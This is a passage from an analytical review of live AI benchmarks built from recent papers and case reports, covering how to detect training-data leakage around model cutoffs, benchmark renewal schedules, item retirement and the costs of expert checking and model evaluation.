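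The programs in this study are not language models, but an agent that can query HPO could benefit in the same way on a live benchmark made from case reports. Blocking access to the report would not prevent this, because its contents are in the disease's profile. A tester could instead give the agent an HPO release from before the report.

### The cost in realism

People often use these models with search, so testing them without it can greatly understate the performance people get. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, models scored 11 to 19 points higher with filtered search than with no search. Even then the filter handicapped the models, because it removed more than half of their search results.

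The right rules for search access depend on what the test is meant to show. Ahmed and colleagues consider current, unrestricted knowledge appropriate for judging how useful a bedside assistant is, but not for showing that it can diagnose unpublished cases. Similarly, SciConBench's filter is meant to stop an agent from finding the Cochrane review, but a doctor with a medical question would want the agent to find it.

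Jung and colleagues therefore also tested three consumer services with no filter. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522, Google AI Overview scored 0.384 and Google AI Mode scored 0.361, while the reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95. More than half of each service's answers contradicted the review on at least one point. The researchers attribute this to poor synthesis because the reviews were online, but the services may not have opened them.

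## Whether score changes at the cutoff show leakage

The usual test of whether leakage raised a model's score is a pre/post comparison, which scores the model separately on items dated before and after its training cutoff. If the model does worse on the later items, researchers commonly infer that it trained on the earlier ones, as Jain and colleagues did from GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench scores.

Inferring leakage from a score change at the cutoff can produce both false negatives and false positives. A model may have trained on the earlier papers and still score no better on questions about them. It may also score worse on questions about later papers without having seen any of the answers to the earlier questions.

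### Scores that do not fall

RealMath makes its questions from theorems in arXiv papers, which are common in training data. Yet the models tested on it did no worse on questions from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) repeated this comparison on a larger scale. They collected 20,277 papers in mathematics and physics from May 2023 to June 2025, then used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from the papers into questions that each have a single definite answer and take more than five steps to solve. After automatic filtering and a human check, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months.

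Eight models answered them, two each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025. The researchers calculated each model's change in score after its cutoff, once for mathematics and once for physics. On average, scores were 2.19 percentage points higher after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78).

That interval treats the 16 changes as independent, but they aren't, because all eight models answered the same questions. If the later physics papers happened to produce easier questions, every physics score would rise together. The results fit this pattern. All eight physics scores rose, by an average of 3.6 points. In mathematics the average rise was only 0.8 points, and two models did worse after their cutoffs, Llama 3.3 70B by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. The published interval is therefore too narrow. Zhang and colleagues call the rise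 a puzzle and suggest that recent arXiv papers may include more trivial ones.

The results also do not rule out a modest leak. o3-mini's cutoff is October 2023, so only about 200 of the mathematics questions date from before it, and chance could easily change the gap between its scores on earlier and later questions by four points. The experiment shows that scores on such questions do not always fall after a cutoff, but they may still fall in some cases.

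### Filling gaps in the same papers

Zhang and colleagues made cloze items from the papers' abstracts to find out whether the papers or the form of the questions explained the result. They had o4-mini mask five meaningful terms in each abstract for the tested model to fill in. Among the papers that RealMath had used, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on those published after their cutoffs. The drops were smaller on Zhang and colleagues' own set of papers. The table shows the three models that took both kinds of test.

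| Change in score after the cutoff (points) | Generated questions, mathematics | Generated questions, physics | Cloze items |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The score drops in the last column are weak evidence by themselves. They come from 400 papers with five blanks each. Even if all 2,000 blanks were independent, the standard error of each change would be about two points, and blanks from the same abstract are not independent. Llama 4 Scout's score rose slightly under another scoring method, which counts shared runs of words.

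The contrast between the columns is more convincing, because all three models did worse on the cloze items relative to both sets of generated questions. Easier recent papers could still explain part of this contrast, since a simple theorem makes an easy question without making the missing words in the abstract easier to guess.

The larger drops in score on RealMath's papers also don't prove that the models had memorised the older abstracts. Authors keep introducing new terms and subjects, which would be harder for a model to fill in even if it had never seen any of the abstracts, old or new.

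### Rewriting known problems

Zhang and colleagues then returned to LiveCodeBench, where models were well known to score lower on problems published after their cutoffs. They had o4-mini rewrite 400 problems from May 2023 to March 2024, changing the names, setting and test case values but keeping the solution method. For example, a problem about matching round brackets became one about square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both done worse on the original problems from after their cutoffs, but neither showed a clear fall on the rewritten ones.

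If the older problems had simply been easier, they should have stayed easier after such light changes. The result therefore suggests that the models had relied on memory of the original wording.

Rewriting had a weaker effect on multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. After its cutoff, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 7.6 points on the original questions and by 5.0 points on the rewritten ones. This makes sense, because a model that knows about an event can recognise it in any wording.

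In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 arXiv papers from the public training data of OLMo 2 7B and made a cloze item and a generated question from each. They then used influence functions to estimate how much each of 10,000 sampled training documents affected the probability of a given response. The source paper had the most influence for 31 of the 40 cloze items, but for only 7 of the generated questions. It was among the top three for all 40 cloze items and for 10 of the generated questions.

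A cloze item repeats most of the abstract word for word, so a strong link to the source is unsurprising. Seven first places among 10,000 documents are far more than chance would produce, so some of the generated questions still had a detectable link to the paper. The experiment does not directly test how scores change at a cutoff, since all 40 papers were in the training data. But it shows that a model can train on a paper and still answer questions about it with little detectable influence from that paper.

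Zhang and colleagues state that the lack of a decline in scores after the cutoff does not rule out contamination. For a benchmark's users, exposure matters less than its effect on the score. If a model has read a paper but gains nothing from it on a rewritten question, its score on that question is still fair. However, flat scores across the cutoff could mean either that the model gained nothing from exposure or that it gained enough to offset harder questions among the older items.

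### Scores that fall without a leak

In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot study that tested models on 200 case reports from each of five half-years, from early 2023 to early 2025. A model got credit for a case only if it answered every question about it correctly. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points lower on cases published after its cutoff.

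Wang and colleagues name two causes, contamination and knowledge obsolescence. Obsolescence means that medicine changed after the model's training ended. Suppose a new drug replaces the standard treatment for a disease in 2025. A model that recommends the old drug would fail the new cases, even if it had solved the older ones without relying on leaked answers. Outdated knowledge is a real weakness in a medical assistant, but it is not leakage, and the pilot cannot separate the two.

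Chance may also have contributed. With 200 cases in each set, the standard error of a difference between two sets is about 5 points, so a fall of nearly 10 points is of borderline statistical significance. The 45.0% was also GPT-5's best result on the older sets, and the best of several results usually includes some luck.

The cases may also have become harder. In a separate check with newer cases, the scores of all nine listed models rose by 1.3 or 1.4 points in July 2025 and then fell by 2.5 to 2.8 points in August. Leakage would not make models with different cutoffs lose points in the same month, so the August cases were probably harder.

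Forecasting offers a cleaner test, because a model cannot memorise the outcome of an event that has not happened. Researchers often backtest forecasting models by asking them to predict events with known outcomes as if from an earlier date. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran the usual check on five leading models with questions from ForecastBench, a live forecasting benchmark. For each model, they took only questions settled at least 30 days after its cutoff, split them at the middle date and compared the model's scores on the two halves.

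The score was the model's improvement in Brier score over a human crowd forecast. Four of the five models scored 0.044 to 0.061 better on the earlier half, and gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who had wrongly placed the cutoff at the middle date would have concluded that these four models had memorised the earlier outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. Training data that ends in December is more informative about February than about August, so a model can forecast February's events better without having seen any outcome. This explanation assumes that the reported cutoffs cover all of the training data. When the researchers compared the models over the same dates, all five gaps shrank. If one model had undisclosed later training, its gap would probably have differed from the others.

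### Why more questions do not settle the matter

Zhang and Stadie express the problem in terms of loss, where a lower loss is better. On a test with right and wrong answers, the loss can be the error rate. For items of a given date and difficulty,

observed loss = honest loss − leakage

or m = m₀ − L. The honest loss, m₀, is what the model would have scored using only information it could legitimately have. L is the amount by which leaked answers reduce the loss. After the cutoff L is zero, so the observed loss is the honest loss. Before the cutoff, the tester sees only the difference between two unknown numbers.

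Suppose a model gets 30% of items from before its training cutoff wrong, and 40% of items from after it. Each row of this table gives a different explanation for the 30% error rate.

| Honest error rate before the cutoff | Reduction from leakage | Observed error rate | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 points | 30% | The older items were easier |
| 40% | 10 points | 30% | The items were equally hard, and some leaked |
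| 55% | 25 points | 30% | The older items were harder, and many leaked |

The scores are the same in all three cases. In the most extreme case, leakage accounts for all of the model's correct answers on the older items. The scores are therefore compatible with any amount of leakage from 0 to 70 points.

In general, if the largest possible loss is 1, the interval runs from 0 to the average of 1 − m. Zhang and Stadie prove that no value in it can be excluded if the tester assumes only that leakage helps on average and stops at the cutoff. Testing more items would give a more precise estimate of the 30% but would not narrow the interval. The same argument applies if the model gets 40% wrong on both sides of the cutoff. It may have had no leaked answers, or enough of them to make up for harder items before the cutoff.

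We judge the extreme case implausible for a strong model from what we know about the model and the items, not from the scores. Narrowing the interval always requires such outside information. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources of it.

### A sudden change at a known cutoff

One way to test for leakage is to compare the model's loss on items from just before and just after the training cutoff, a method statisticians call regression discontinuity. Items usually become harder or less familiar gradually, while access to leaked answers stops at the cutoff. If that is right, a sudden rise in loss at the cutoff must come from leakage.

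Zhang and Stadie applied it to 1,055 dated problems from LiveCodeBench. To allow for changes in difficulty, they measured each model's success rate relative to models with cutoffs in 2025. GPT-4o's relative success rate fell by 9.0 points at its cutoff, October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff, April 2024. Neither model's rate fell significantly at any of the other five dates tested.

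A general change in difficulty would not make scores fall at each model's own cutoff. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the problems, GPT-4o's scores no longer fell clearly at its cutoff. These two findings come from different methods, and together they are strong evidence that GPT-4o had memorised some of the older problems.

The method measures leakage only near the cutoff, where there may be less of it. A paper posted a week before the cutoff may not have reached the training data, while other websites have had years to copy and discuss an older paper. A small score change at the cutoff therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect of leakage on older items.

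### Comparison with a clean model

The other source of information is a control model that cannot have trained on any of the items. Its scores may change between the older and newer items because of difficulty or recency, but not because of leakage. The tester subtracts the control's change from the tested model's change, a method called difference-in-differences. If the tested model's score falls by 10 points and the control's falls by 4, leakage added an estimated 6 points to the tested model's score on the older items.

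The control can be better or worse overall than the tested model, but the method requires that, without leakage, both would have lost the same number of points. A very weak control fails this condition because, if it solves almost nothing in either period, its score cannot fall much when the items get harder. The method then counts nearly all of the tested model's loss as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie found that the leakage estimate depended on which model they used as the control. On forecasting questions, they first chose GPT-5 as the control for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B because the two had changed in similar ways on questions that neither could have memorised. Qwen and four other models had all looked contaminated in the plain comparison, but none showed significant leakage with GPT-5 as the control. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimate for Qwen rose to 0.055.

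These negative results don't rule out small leaks, because the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098 in Brier score, depending on the model.

### Planted leaks

To check their methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one open model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), except for differences in news-style documents about forecasting questions. These documents included the outcomes in one copy's training data and omitted them in the other's. Each question had between 0 and 64 such documents, assigned at random.

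The copy with the outcomes did no better than the other on questions without documents. Its advantage in Brier score grew with the number of documents, from about 0.01 with one to 0.063 with 64. Both copies had learned about recent events, but only the copy with the outcomes had a large change in score at the artificial cutoff, 0.052 compared with 0.012 for the other.

The method therefore detected the leak but overstated its size. The true average gain per question was 0.024, less than half the estimate. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no" in general. This made its forecasts worse after the cutoff, and the earlier scores looked better by comparison. Zhang and Stadie recommend reading such a change as the total effect of contamination around the cutoff, not as the gain per leaked item.

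Their one positive result among recent forecasting models should be read with the same caution. GPT-5.5 showed a change of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when the researchers compared it with forecasts that related OpenAI models made before the events, but this estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. A comparison with models from other companies gave a change of 0.034, which was not significant.

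### What a partial memory is worth

A model need not remember an outcome clearly for leakage to improve its forecast. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the fraction of the gap between the forecast and the true outcome that leakage closes. If w is 0, leakage has no effect, and if w is 1, the model predicts the outcome with certainty.

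Suppose an event happened, so the outcome is 1, and a model would have given it a probability of 0.4 without leakage. The Brier loss without leakage is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. With w = 0.5, leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, from 0.4 to 0.7, and the loss falls to (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, a reduction of 0.27, or 75%.

The general rule follows from the remaining error, which is 1 − w times the honest error. The Brier score squares errors, so the remaining loss is (1 − w)² times the honest loss, and the share saved is

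1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

For w = 0.5 this is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, as in the example. For w = 0.3 it is 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, so a model that moves 30% of the way to the truth gets about half of the full benefit.

When the researchers tested this rule on the planted leaks, it predicted most of the results well but overstated the gain on the hardest questions. The model apparently used the leaked material less when the outcome was surprising.

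### From forecasts to research papers

Items made from papers usually have right and wrong answers, and the w(2 − w) rule does not hold for them. Zhang and Stadie give a replacement in which leakage adds w(1 − p₀) to a model's expected score, where p₀ is the probability that the model would solve the item without leakage and w is the probability that it reproduces a memorised answer. With p₀ = 0.4 and w = 0.5, the chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7. This is half of the possible gain of 0.6, whereas the w(2 − w) rule would give three quarters.

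Leakage still raises scores most on items the model would otherwise fail. With w = 0.5, an item the model would solve 90% of the time gains 5 percentage points, and one it would solve 10% of the time gains 45. A leak therefore inflates scores most on benchmarks that are deliberately hard.

The rest of the argument holds for any score with a fixed maximum and minimum. Observed loss is honest loss minus leakage, and scores alone leave a wide interval. Both remedies are available in principle, but it is less certain that their assumptions hold for papers.

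The assumption that leakage stops at the cutoff is weaker for papers than for events because a theorem, unlike the outcome of an event, may be public before its official date. Some items dated after the cutoff would then have leaked too, making the score change at the cutoff look smaller. Training data newer than the reported cutoff would have the same effect.

Scores without leakage are also less certain to change gradually, because a builder may alter the items from one month to the next. ArXivMath moved to harder questions in August 2026. For a model with a cutoff at the end of July, the harder questions would start immediately after the cutoff, and any fall in its score would look like leakage. Other models' scores on the same questions could correct for this. They would also have to replace the crowd forecasts that Zhang and Stadie used to adjust for difficulty, since research questions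 rarely have anything comparable.

Recency probably matters less in mathematics than in forecasting. A mathematics question that defines all its terms does not require knowledge of recent events, although knowing recent techniques may help a model answer it. Recency probably matters more in medicine than in mathematics, because the correct treatment can change.

The main practical obstacle is the small number of questions. ArXivMath averages about 35 a month, so comparing the two months before a cutoff with the two months after would use about 70 questions per side. For a model that scores around 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.5 points. Zhang and Stadie count an effect as reliably detectable at 2.8 times the standard error, which here is 24 points. Comparing models on the same questions would reduce the error somewhat, but a leak that raised scores by 5 points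 would probably still go undetected.

### Public tests against private ones

ArxivRoll measures leakage without a cutoff, by comparing a model's scores on old public benchmarks with its scores on new private items. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, call the result a Rugged Score. For a public and a private test in the same field, it is

2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

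A model that scores 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one gets 2 × (80 − 40) / (80 + 40), or about 0.67. Equal scores give 0. Liang and colleagues average this value over several fields and add a similar comparison for tests that have no counterpart. Qwen2.5-72B got 1.41, Phi-3-mini 1.27 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.48. Liang and colleagues conclude that the Qwen and Phi models' abilities are the most overestimated.

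The public and private tests differ in what they measure as well as in age. The public tests are mainly MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which use multiple-choice questions to test academic knowledge. In the private tests, models reorder, complete or continue passages from arXiv papers. A model may know a lot of economics and still be poor at putting shuffled sentences in order. The gap would then be large even if the model had never seen either test.

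Some of the private scores also look like formatting failures. Every private question has four options, so random guessing would give about 25%. Qwen2.5-72B scored 3.4% when choosing the next passage in computer science papers, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 37.8%. Lack of knowledge alone would not explain a score so far below chance. The researchers limited responses to 50 tokens and required an exact match, so a model that began with an explanation could be marked wrong whichever option it chose. The low private scores raise the 72B model's Rugged Score, which is twice that of Qwen2.5-7B (0.70).

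A second Rugged Score measures how much a model's private scores vary between fields, as a sign that its developer trained it unevenly. The values are small, from 0.22% to 1.30%. Because the private tests mostly require reconstructing text, similar scores in biology and economics do not show that a model knows both subjects equally well.

ArxivRoll could support a better comparison in future. Liang and colleagues publish each private set after using it and plan to add the expired sets to the public side. They could then compare old and new items with the same format and scoring. This would avoid comparing an academic quiz with a reading puzzle, although the items would still differ in topic and difficulty.

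### A rerun with later papers

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *ResearchBench*, repeating their tests on only the papers published after July 2024. The full benchmark has 1,386 papers from 2024 onwards in 12 disciplines. Models pick out the earlier papers that inspired a study, write a hypothesis based on them, and judge the study's real hypothesis against alternatives. In the table, the ranking score is the share of comparisons that a model got right in both possible orders of the two hypotheses.

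| All papers → papers after July 2024 | Finding inspirations (%) | Composing hypotheses (%) | Ranking hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.65 → 45.22 | 53.37 → 53.16 | 27.00 → 34.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.87 → 44.30 | 50.92 → 50.71 | 8.17 → 13.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.46 → 42.41 | 50.15 → 49.88 | 12.83 → 20.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.78 → 43.83 | 53.79 → 53.36 | 76.44 → 72.36 |

Liu and colleagues describe the results as very close and conclude that their method effectively avoids contamination. The results are very close on the first two tasks but not on the ranking task, where GPT-4o gained 8 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 4.

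For some models, the rerun could not have revealed a leak. GPT-4o has a reported cutoff of October 2023 and Llama 3.1 of December 2023, so every paper in the benchmark was published after their training data ends, except where a preprint came out earlier. GPT-4o's gain of 8 points is therefore unlikely to come from leakage, and it shows how much a score can change when only the selection of papers changes.

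The rerun is more informative about Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the model's June 2024 cutoff falls within the period. The model's scores on the first two tasks hardly changed. But the full set also includes the later papers, so the comparison understates any difference between earlier and later papers. If later papers made up half of the benchmark, a 4-point gap would appear in the table as 2 points.

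DeepSeek-V3's fall in ranking is the most suspicious result. Using GPT-4o as a clean control would give a leakage estimate of 12 points, but GPT-4o is a poor match because it started from 27% and DeepSeek-V3 from 76%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a closer match. It started from 77.67% and rose by 1.4 points, which would lower the estimate to 5.5 points, but its cutoff is April 2024, so it may have trained on some of the papers. DeepSeek has not stated a cutoff for DeepSeek-V3, so a tester also would not know where to look for a sudden change.

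## Update schedules, retirement of old items and the cost of renewal

Researchers can rarely tell from a model's scores whether it was trained on a benchmark's source papers. Builders of live benchmarks therefore try to replace items before newer models could have learned the answers. How often they need to do this depends on the training cutoffs of the models they compare, and their ability to keep up is limited largely by money and experts' time.

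### The clean window for a set of models

As explained earlier, the clean window for a comparison opens after the latest cutoff among its models. If the cutoffs are T₁, T₂ and so on, then

clean window = from the day after max(T₁, T₂, …) to the last day of collecting papers

Adding a model can shorten the window for all the others but can never lengthen it.

Li and colleagues list the reported training cutoffs of the eight models in BioStudyBench, whose source papers run to the end of September 2026. The table gives the clean window for four possible comparisons among these models. Where a developer reported only a month, the cutoff is taken to be the end of that month.

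| Models compared | Latest cutoff | Window opens | Days to 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B alone | September 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 365 |
| The four open-weight models | January 2026 (GLM 5.3) | 1 February 2026 | 242 |
| All except Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 May 2026 (GPT-6 Luna) | 19 May 2026 | 135 |
| All eight | June 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 1 July 2026 | 92 |

Including Opus 5.5 shortens the window of usable papers for the other seven models by 43 days, or nearly a third. The papers from those days were published after the seven models' training cutoffs, but Opus may have trained on them.

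Adding a ninth model could shrink the window further. Of the 2,131 studies on Li and colleagues' shortlist, 913 first appeared in July, 698 in August and 520 in September. If the new model's training data ended on 31 July, 1,218 studies (57%) would remain usable. A cutoff of 31 August would leave only 520, and a cutoff of 30 September would leave none. The benchmark has just 25 tasks. If they are spread over the three months in the same way as the shortlist, about 14 would remain usable with the July cutoff and about six with the August cutoff. With six tasks, each would be worth 17 percentage points, which is too coarse for ranking models.

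Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks expire once the models' training cutoffs pass September 2026, but they point out that their pipeline can still build a new set for each generation of models.

Benchmark builders can test a new model on papers published between the end of its training data and its release. Wang and colleagues, who built LiveClin, put the lag between the two dates at about six to eight months, but it can be shorter. Opus 5.5 has training data up to June 2026, and Li and colleagues had tested it by early December, so its lag was at most about five months. A shorter lag leaves fewer new papers for testing a model when it comes out and makes existing items expire sooner.

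### When a test has only one task

Expiry is especially damaging when a test consists of one expensive task. Suppose a research group asks several models to invent a method for training AI that is as good as a human method published after the models' cutoffs, and every attempt requires expensive experiments.

If a newer model then does better, but its training data include the paper on the human method, its higher score could reflect better research, knowledge of the answer or both. To compare the old and new models fairly, the group would need a different method that none of them knew, and would have to pay for the experiments again. This problem is worse for a test with a single task, because a benchmark with dozens of items from different dates can lose some and keep the rest.

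### Promised and actual schedules

Builders have promised anything from weekly to twice-yearly updates. The table compares their plans with the editions they have reported.

| Benchmark | Plan | Editions reported |
|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath | Monthly, with retirement after three months | Ten from December 2025 to October 2026, with none for July |
| ArXivLean | Quarterly | March, June and September 2026 |
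| LiveBench | One-sixth of the questions replaced each month | Two updates by late 2024, and a leaderboard dated December 2025 |
| LiveClin | All cases replaced every January and July | One, with cases from the first half of 2025 |
| LiveXiv | About 16,000 new questions a month | Four numbered versions made from recent papers |
| LemmaBench | Up to weekly if needed | August 2025, February 2026 and April 2026 |

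MathArena has the best documented record of updates. Dekoninck and colleagues missed only one of eleven monthly ArXivMath editions, because they lacked funds. After the October edition, 157 of the 387 questions were active, and the retired ones remained available. ArXivLean is updated less often because translating theorems into Lean is expensive. All three of its planned editions appeared.

LiveBench was at first renewed more slowly than planned. White and colleagues released it in June 2024 and intended to renew the whole benchmark about every six months. They had completed two updates by the time they wrote a version of their paper that includes models from November 2024. The first update added 90 questions without replacing any, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000 questions, or 13%.

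*Position* (Oh, 2026) studies how reliable leaderboard rankings are, using a copy of the LiveBench leaderboard from 23 December 2025. By then LiveBench had grown from 18 tasks to 21 and listed 58 models, more than the maximum of 50 that White and colleagues had set to limit costs. The date shows that the leaderboard was still available after 18 months, but not how many of its questions were recent.

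Wang and colleagues plan to collect, check and publish the preceding six months' cases for LiveClin within the first two weeks of each January and July. Their paper reports one full edition. The paper's newest data come from August 2025, so the team may have written it before the first replacement was due in January 2026.

After the first version of LiveXiv, Shabtay and colleagues made three more from recent papers and, for comparison, another from papers more than ten years old. They identify the versions by number, not date, so the monthly pace is unconfirmed. *LemmaBench* describes weekly updates as a possibility, not a commitment. Its three batches came at intervals of roughly five and three months.

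LiveXiv and LemmaBench can make new items with almost no human work, while every ArXivMath edition needs a human reviewer. Yet ArXivMath has published new editions the most regularly of the three. An automatic pipeline evidently doesn't guarantee regular editions, because someone still has to pay for the tests, examine the results and publish them.

### How old an item is when it retires

An item's source paper may have been public for months before its edition came out, so the item is older than the edition. ArXivMath turns each month's papers into an edition early in the next month and retires that edition three months later. A paper from 1 August is therefore about four months old when its question retires in early December. A new model released while the question is active could have trained on the paper only if the model came out less than four months after its training cutoff.

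LiveClin's items get much older. Under the plan, a case report from 1 July enters the January edition and stays until the following July, when it is a year old. A model released at the end of March, six months after its cutoff, could have trained on half of the case reports in the January edition, because its data would run to the end of September. A model released at the end of June with the same lag could have trained on all of them. With an eight-month lag, the June model's data would run to the end of October and could still cover four of the edition's six months.

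Wang and colleagues call the lag an effective window for controlling contamination. It protects a new edition well, but protects it much less in the months before its replacement. Builders could fix this without collecting more cases by scoring each model only on cases published after its training cutoff. The newest models would then be scored on fewer cases, and different models would be scored on different sets of cases.

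Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, which is some evidence that faster retirement works. However, as the earlier comparisons at the cutoff showed, scores can also be consistent when the older items leaked but happened to be harder.

### Replacing everything or only a part

When builders replace a whole edition, as planned for LiveClin, all the items come from the same recent period. The builders then have to run every model on the whole test again, unless they estimate the old models' scores from a few reruns. Some older models may no longer be available because their developers have withdrawn them.

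Replacing only some of the questions at each update costs less because models have to answer only the new ones. White and colleagues planned to run at most 50 models on at most 200 questions a month, which would take up to 10,000 responses. Running 50 models on all 1,000 questions would take 50,000. The leaderboard also changes less abruptly, since five-sixths of the questions stay the same.

Those older questions are also the method's weakness. If each question stays for six monthly updates, it is private for the first month and public for the other five, so most of the score always comes from questions that developers could have seen. Some questions may stay even longer, because White and colleagues choose what to replace partly by age and partly by how well current models do on it, so a difficult task might stay through several updates.

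ArXivMath combines the two methods. Each monthly edition has new questions, but MathArena's overall score uses the three most recent editions, so about a third of the ArXivMath questions behind it change each month. This makes the test larger, with 157 questions instead of the 57 in the August edition, and each question is dropped after three months.

### Publishing items at once or after a delay

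White and colleagues keep LiveBench's new questions private for a month, so on the planned schedule about a sixth of the benchmark is always private. MathArena publishes its questions with the models' responses, and relies on new papers and on retiring questions early to limit contamination. Publication lets anyone check a label or a disputed grade, which matters because even careful review misses some faulty items. Outsiders cannot find such faults in LiveBench's new questions during the first month.

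Delaying the release of a paper-based benchmark protects its questions better than its answers, because the source papers are public from the start and a model can learn the results from them. The delay hides which papers the builder chose and how the questions are worded, so developers cannot train on the exact items or use them to choose between versions of a model. It gives less protection against a company that runs its model on its own servers, since the company receives every question during testing.

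*LemmaBench* proposes using retired editions as training data, on the grounds that later editions will contain different lemmas. This avoids memorised answers, but models trained on old editions would still get practice with the form of the test. MathArena's training experiment, described earlier, suggests that such practice can raise scores on new items.

### Tuning a model to one edition

A developer can raise a score without training on any of the items. Suppose it makes ten versions of a model, tests them all on the same edition and announces only the best result. If each version would answer 80% of such questions correctly in the long run, the standard error of its score on 57 questions is

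√(0.8 × 0.2 / 57) = 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points

The best of ten independent results is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the developer could expect to announce about 88%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the real gain would be smaller. The gain also shrinks as the test gets larger. For a model that solves 35% of LiveClin's 1,407 cases, the same calculation gives about 2 points.

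If a developer tests many versions of a model on the same questions and keeps the best one, part of that version's score may be due to luck. That part should disappear on the next edition of the benchmark, so frequent replacement limits this kind of tuning, provided that readers look at the new score and not the old one. When the questions are public, a developer can run these tests privately, so counting official submissions would not reveal how many versions it tried.

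Wang and colleagues run a private leaderboard for LiveClin, with new cases each month, to detect models that have been tuned to the public cases. They draw three cases from each of 72 disease groups, compared with 30 per group for the public edition, and physicians check them in the same way. A tuned model should score well on the public cases and worse on the private ones, while other models should score about the same on both.

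The first two private sets, from July and August 2025, had 140 items each and are the newer cases mentioned earlier. Scores changed little and rankings were stable, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the monitoring protects the benchmark. But these results are only a baseline, because most of the nine models tested were older than the latest cases in the public edition, which were published in June 2025. Their developers therefore had no opportunity to tune them to that edition.

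The results are also surprisingly uniform. In July, all nine models gained 1.3 or 1.4 points, whether they had started at 9% or 35%. With 140 cases, one case is worth 0.7 points, and the standard error for a model that scores 35% is about 4 points. Such similar gains across nine models are hard to explain with so small a sample, so the figures need confirmation.

Even with sound data, one month's private set would reveal only heavy tuning. A 5-point gain on the public edition could easily be indistinguishable from random variation. Combining six months of private sets would give 840 cases and a standard error of about 1.6 points, enough to detect a gain of that size, but by then the public edition would be due for replacement.

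### What it costs to make an edition

The main costs of an edition are generating the items, having experts check them and running the models. Wang and colleagues give a budget for all three in a LiveClin update. The last two columns of the table show this budget per case and per question, based on the 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions in the first edition.

| Stage of a LiveClin update | Time (days) | Cost | Per case | Per question |
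|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and sorting cases | 0.8 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Generating questions | 0.5 | $3,500 | $2.49 | $0.53 |
| Checking, mostly by physicians | 9.0 | $45,000 | $31.98 | $6.81 |
| Running the models | 1.0 | $5,000 | $3.55 | $0.76 |
| Total | 11.3 | $53,500 | $38.02 | $8.10 |

Checking accounts for 84% of the budget. The estimate is close to what the first edition required, 1,772 hours of physicians' work at a cost of $42,304. That is about $30 for each case in the final set, or $6.40 per question. The 239 physicians worked an average of 7.4 hours each. Wang and colleagues would need about 25 physicians working eight hours a day to do the same work in nine days.

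The total also depends heavily on wages. Wang and colleagues paid about $24 an hour. At $100 an hour, the same checking would cost about $177,000, which few academic groups could afford twice a year. The monthly private sets, at 140 cases a month, would add about $29,000 over six months if their cases cost as much to generate and check as the public ones.

ArXivMath is much cheaper to make. One edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes one day of human review. For the 57 questions of August 2026, that is $1.75 per question plus about eight minutes of a reviewer's time, assuming an eight-hour day and including time spent on rejected candidates. The total would be about $5 per question if the reviewer's time cost $24 an hour, as in LiveClin, and about $16 at $100 an hour.

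These figures do not make ArXivMath's method the better choice for every purpose. With a short mathematical answer, the reviewer has one claim to compare with the paper. A LiveClin case has nearly five questions on average, each with ten options, and the physicians check both that each answer agrees with the case report and that a solver could work it out from the information given up to that point.

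### What it costs to run the models

For ArXivMath, running the models costs far more than making the questions. Dekoninck and colleagues publish each model's average cost per problem over MathArena's three active benchmarks. The last column below multiplies this average by 57, the number of August questions. The estimate is rough because cost per problem may differ between the benchmarks.

| Model | Average cost per problem | Estimated cost for 57 questions |
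|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $11.49 | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3.92 | $223 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3.70 | $211 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.07 | $61 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | $0.41 | $23 |

Testing these five models would cost about $1,170, nearly twelve times the cost of the model calls used to make the edition. Gemini accounts for more than half of that. A builder could save money by leaving out the expensive models, but these may be the ones readers most want to compare.

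Dekoninck and colleagues say that MathArena skipped its July 2026 edition because they lacked the funds to create and evaluate it. Creating an edition takes only about $100 and a day's work, so most of the missing money was presumably for evaluation. They also describe testing every model on every benchmark as prohibitively expensive.

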